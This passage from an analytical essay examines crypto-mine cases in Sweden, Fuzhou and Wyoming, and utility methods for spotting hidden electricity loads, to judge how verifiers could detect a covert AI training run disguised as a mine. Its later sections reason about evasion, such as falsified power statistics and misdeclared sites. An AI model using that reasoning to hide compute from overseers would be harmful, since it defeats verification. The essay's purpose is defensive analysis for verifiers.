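HIVE's argument is mainly legal. The company says its Swedish subsidiaries sold hashrate as a service, which would give them an identifiable customer. The tax agency began rejecting their VAT claims in December 2022, and two levels of court have ruled against HIVE. The company applied in July 2026 for permission to make a final appeal, and has set aside 822 million kronor ($84.7 million) for the whole dispute. Counting the ASICs in the building would not have settled whether the subsidiaries had such a customer, because that depended on the contracts and the tax law.

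Northern Data and the agency also disagree about the facts. The agency has proposed refusing VAT claims of about 300 million kronor at one subsidiary and 218 million at another, including possible penalties. Northern Data says that it supplied infrastructure and services to other companies, and that the agency may have relied on incomplete operating data. Police searched company premises in Germany and Sweden in September 2025 and arrested four people on suspicion of VAT fraud. No court had made a criminal finding against the company when The Energy Mag published its account.

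Northern Data also says the authorities misunderstood its GPU cloud business. If a site has GPUs, even a thorough inspection today cannot establish what they were used for three years ago. Investigators would need records from that time, such as pool payments and customer invoices.

HIVE is converting a 7 MW site in Sweden for AI and plans to do the same at its 32 MW site in Boden. The Swedish buildings that officials said were mines rather than data centres may soon qualify as data centres under any definition.

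### A protected mine in Fuzhou

Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou in China's Jiangxi province, protected a large cryptocurrency mine that its owner, Genesis Technology, presented as a data-centre project. From 2017 to 2021 he helped the company, which belonged to Jiumu Group, to obtain subsidies, finance and electricity.

Chinese state media later reported that the company had run more than 160,000 mining machines and used about a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. Many miners at that time used Bitmain's S9, which the Congressional Research Service lists at 1,372 watts. If all the machines were S9s, they would have drawn about 220 MW, not counting cooling. The local electricity company would almost certainly have noticed a load that large.

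According to the same reports, Xiao and others had departments falsify statistical reports and change the category in which they recorded the electricity, to hide the mining. The power could stay in the city's total under a false category. The city's summary of electricity use by industry would therefore have misled a verifier who relied on it, and the original meter readings and customer contracts would have been safer evidence.

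The party's disciplinary authorities, who had power over the local officials, announced an investigation of Xiao in May 2021 and listed support for mining among Xiao's offences that November. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The bribes, worth about 125 million yuan, also involved other businesses, so the sentence does not show how severely China punishes a mislabelled mine.

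The official announcements do not make clear whether the electricity records prompted the investigation or only supported it later, so Fuzhou is a better example of how officials can protect a false description than of how to detect one.

### The mine near a Wyoming missile base

The American government's case against MineOne concerned a site that the company openly described as a cryptocurrency mine. In June 2022 MineOne, whose majority owners were Chinese nationals, bought land within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Cheyenne, Wyoming. The base operates part of the country's nuclear missile force. MineOne then equipped the land for mining.

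MineOne did not notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The Treasury Department says the committee investigated after a tip from the public. The *New York Times* revealed in 2023 that Microsoft, which has a data centre nearby, had also reported the mine to the committee in August 2022. Microsoft acknowledged it had no direct sign of malicious activity, but it was worried about the mine's computing power and location.

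In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120. The order's two main reasons were that the site was very close to the base, and that some of its specialised equipment came from abroad and could help with surveillance or espionage.

The government did not allege in the order that the mining was fake or that anyone had used the site for spying. It did not have to prove either, because the law requires only credible evidence that a foreign owner might take action that threatens national security. The government did not publish its evidence.

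Some of these concerns would be easier to test than others. An inspector could settle the concern about computing power by checking that the halls contained only Bitcoin ASICs. Power accounting is a reasonable way to look for a training run, but not for surveillance equipment, which can be small and use very little power. Even if mining accounted for 99.9% of a 45 MW site's electricity, the remaining 45 kW could run many listening devices.

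A few days before the order, the American mining company CleanSpark had agreed to buy MineOne's two sites in Cheyenne, where it planned to mine with its own machines. The government had objected to the mine's ownership and location, not to mining itself.

The Congressional Research Service notes that a Senate Intelligence Committee report would direct intelligence agencies to help law enforcement shut down mines that threaten national security. Calling a site a mine can attract officials' attention instead of deflecting it, at least in places like Cheyenne.

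### Mines that utilities found in their own records

Utilities have found many undeclared mines by looking for customers who use too much electricity. Parshall describes how, in 2018, the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, found people running mines at home by looking for long-lasting rises in household electricity use. The utility disconnected them or fined them for exceeding the capacity of their connection.

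Other utilities have used equally simple rules. In Sacramento, California, the utility listed customers whose average load was above 3.8 kilowatts, about three times that of an ordinary household, and gave the lists to the police. In Russia, inspectors are likely to visit a flat that uses more than 30 to 40% of its building's electricity. Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to detect 5,133 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025.

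A utility can also find power that bypasses the customer's meter. It measures the electricity entering part of the network, subtracts what the customers' meters recorded, and looks for places where the difference is too large. BC Hydro in Canada did this with about 9,000 devices to find cannabis farms that were stealing power. Parshall estimates that each farm used 20 to 40 kilowatts and reports that the utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

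These methods detect power use that is unusual for the type of customer, such as a flat using as much as a small factory. A registered mine is expected to use a lot of power at all hours, so a training run of the same size would not trigger any of these rules. The subtraction method is more useful, because a utility could use it to find a second, unmetered supply to a hidden AI hall.

### How far these cases apply to hidden training

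Authorities in Sweden and Fuzhou concluded that someone had described a mine as a different kind of computing business. An operator hiding a training run would do the opposite and describe an AI site as a mine, which should be easier to check in one respect. A company can describe almost any computer as providing data services, and Swedish officials had to work through contracts and accounts to challenge that description. A mining claim is more specific, because a real mine continually produces proofs of work and normally receives coins for them. An operator with neither will have trouble explaining why.

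Swedish officials acted because companies were claiming VAT refunds that miners should not receive. The tax agency would have less financial reason to investigate a company that pretended to be a miner and claimed no refund. It would lose nothing, so it might never investigate. But forgoing the refund would be expensive for the company. At $25,000 each, the 20,000 H100s in Parshall's training run would cost $500 million, and the Swedish VAT on them would be $125 million. To reclaim the VAT, the operator would have to tell the tax agency that it was doing something other than mining.

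Hidden AI training would pose much the same problem as the Fuzhou case. A government that wanted to conceal a training run could control the electricity statistics, the register of mining sites and the local inspectors. An international verifier who received only official summaries would then be relying on the government that was hiding the run. The Fuzhou investigators had authority over the officials they were investigating, but a treaty inspector would have only the access that the treaty provided.

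All three cases were slow compared with the two years that Parshall allows for a training run. HIVE's dispute had lasted more than three and a half years when the company sought a final appeal. The mine in Fuzhou had official support for about four years. The order against MineOne came 23 months after the company bought the land. Much of the delay in Sweden came from tax lawsuits that followed the agency's first decisions, and a treaty inspector would not have to wait for those to end. But in each case the authorities already had legal powers over the people involved, and a verifier without such powers could easily take longer.
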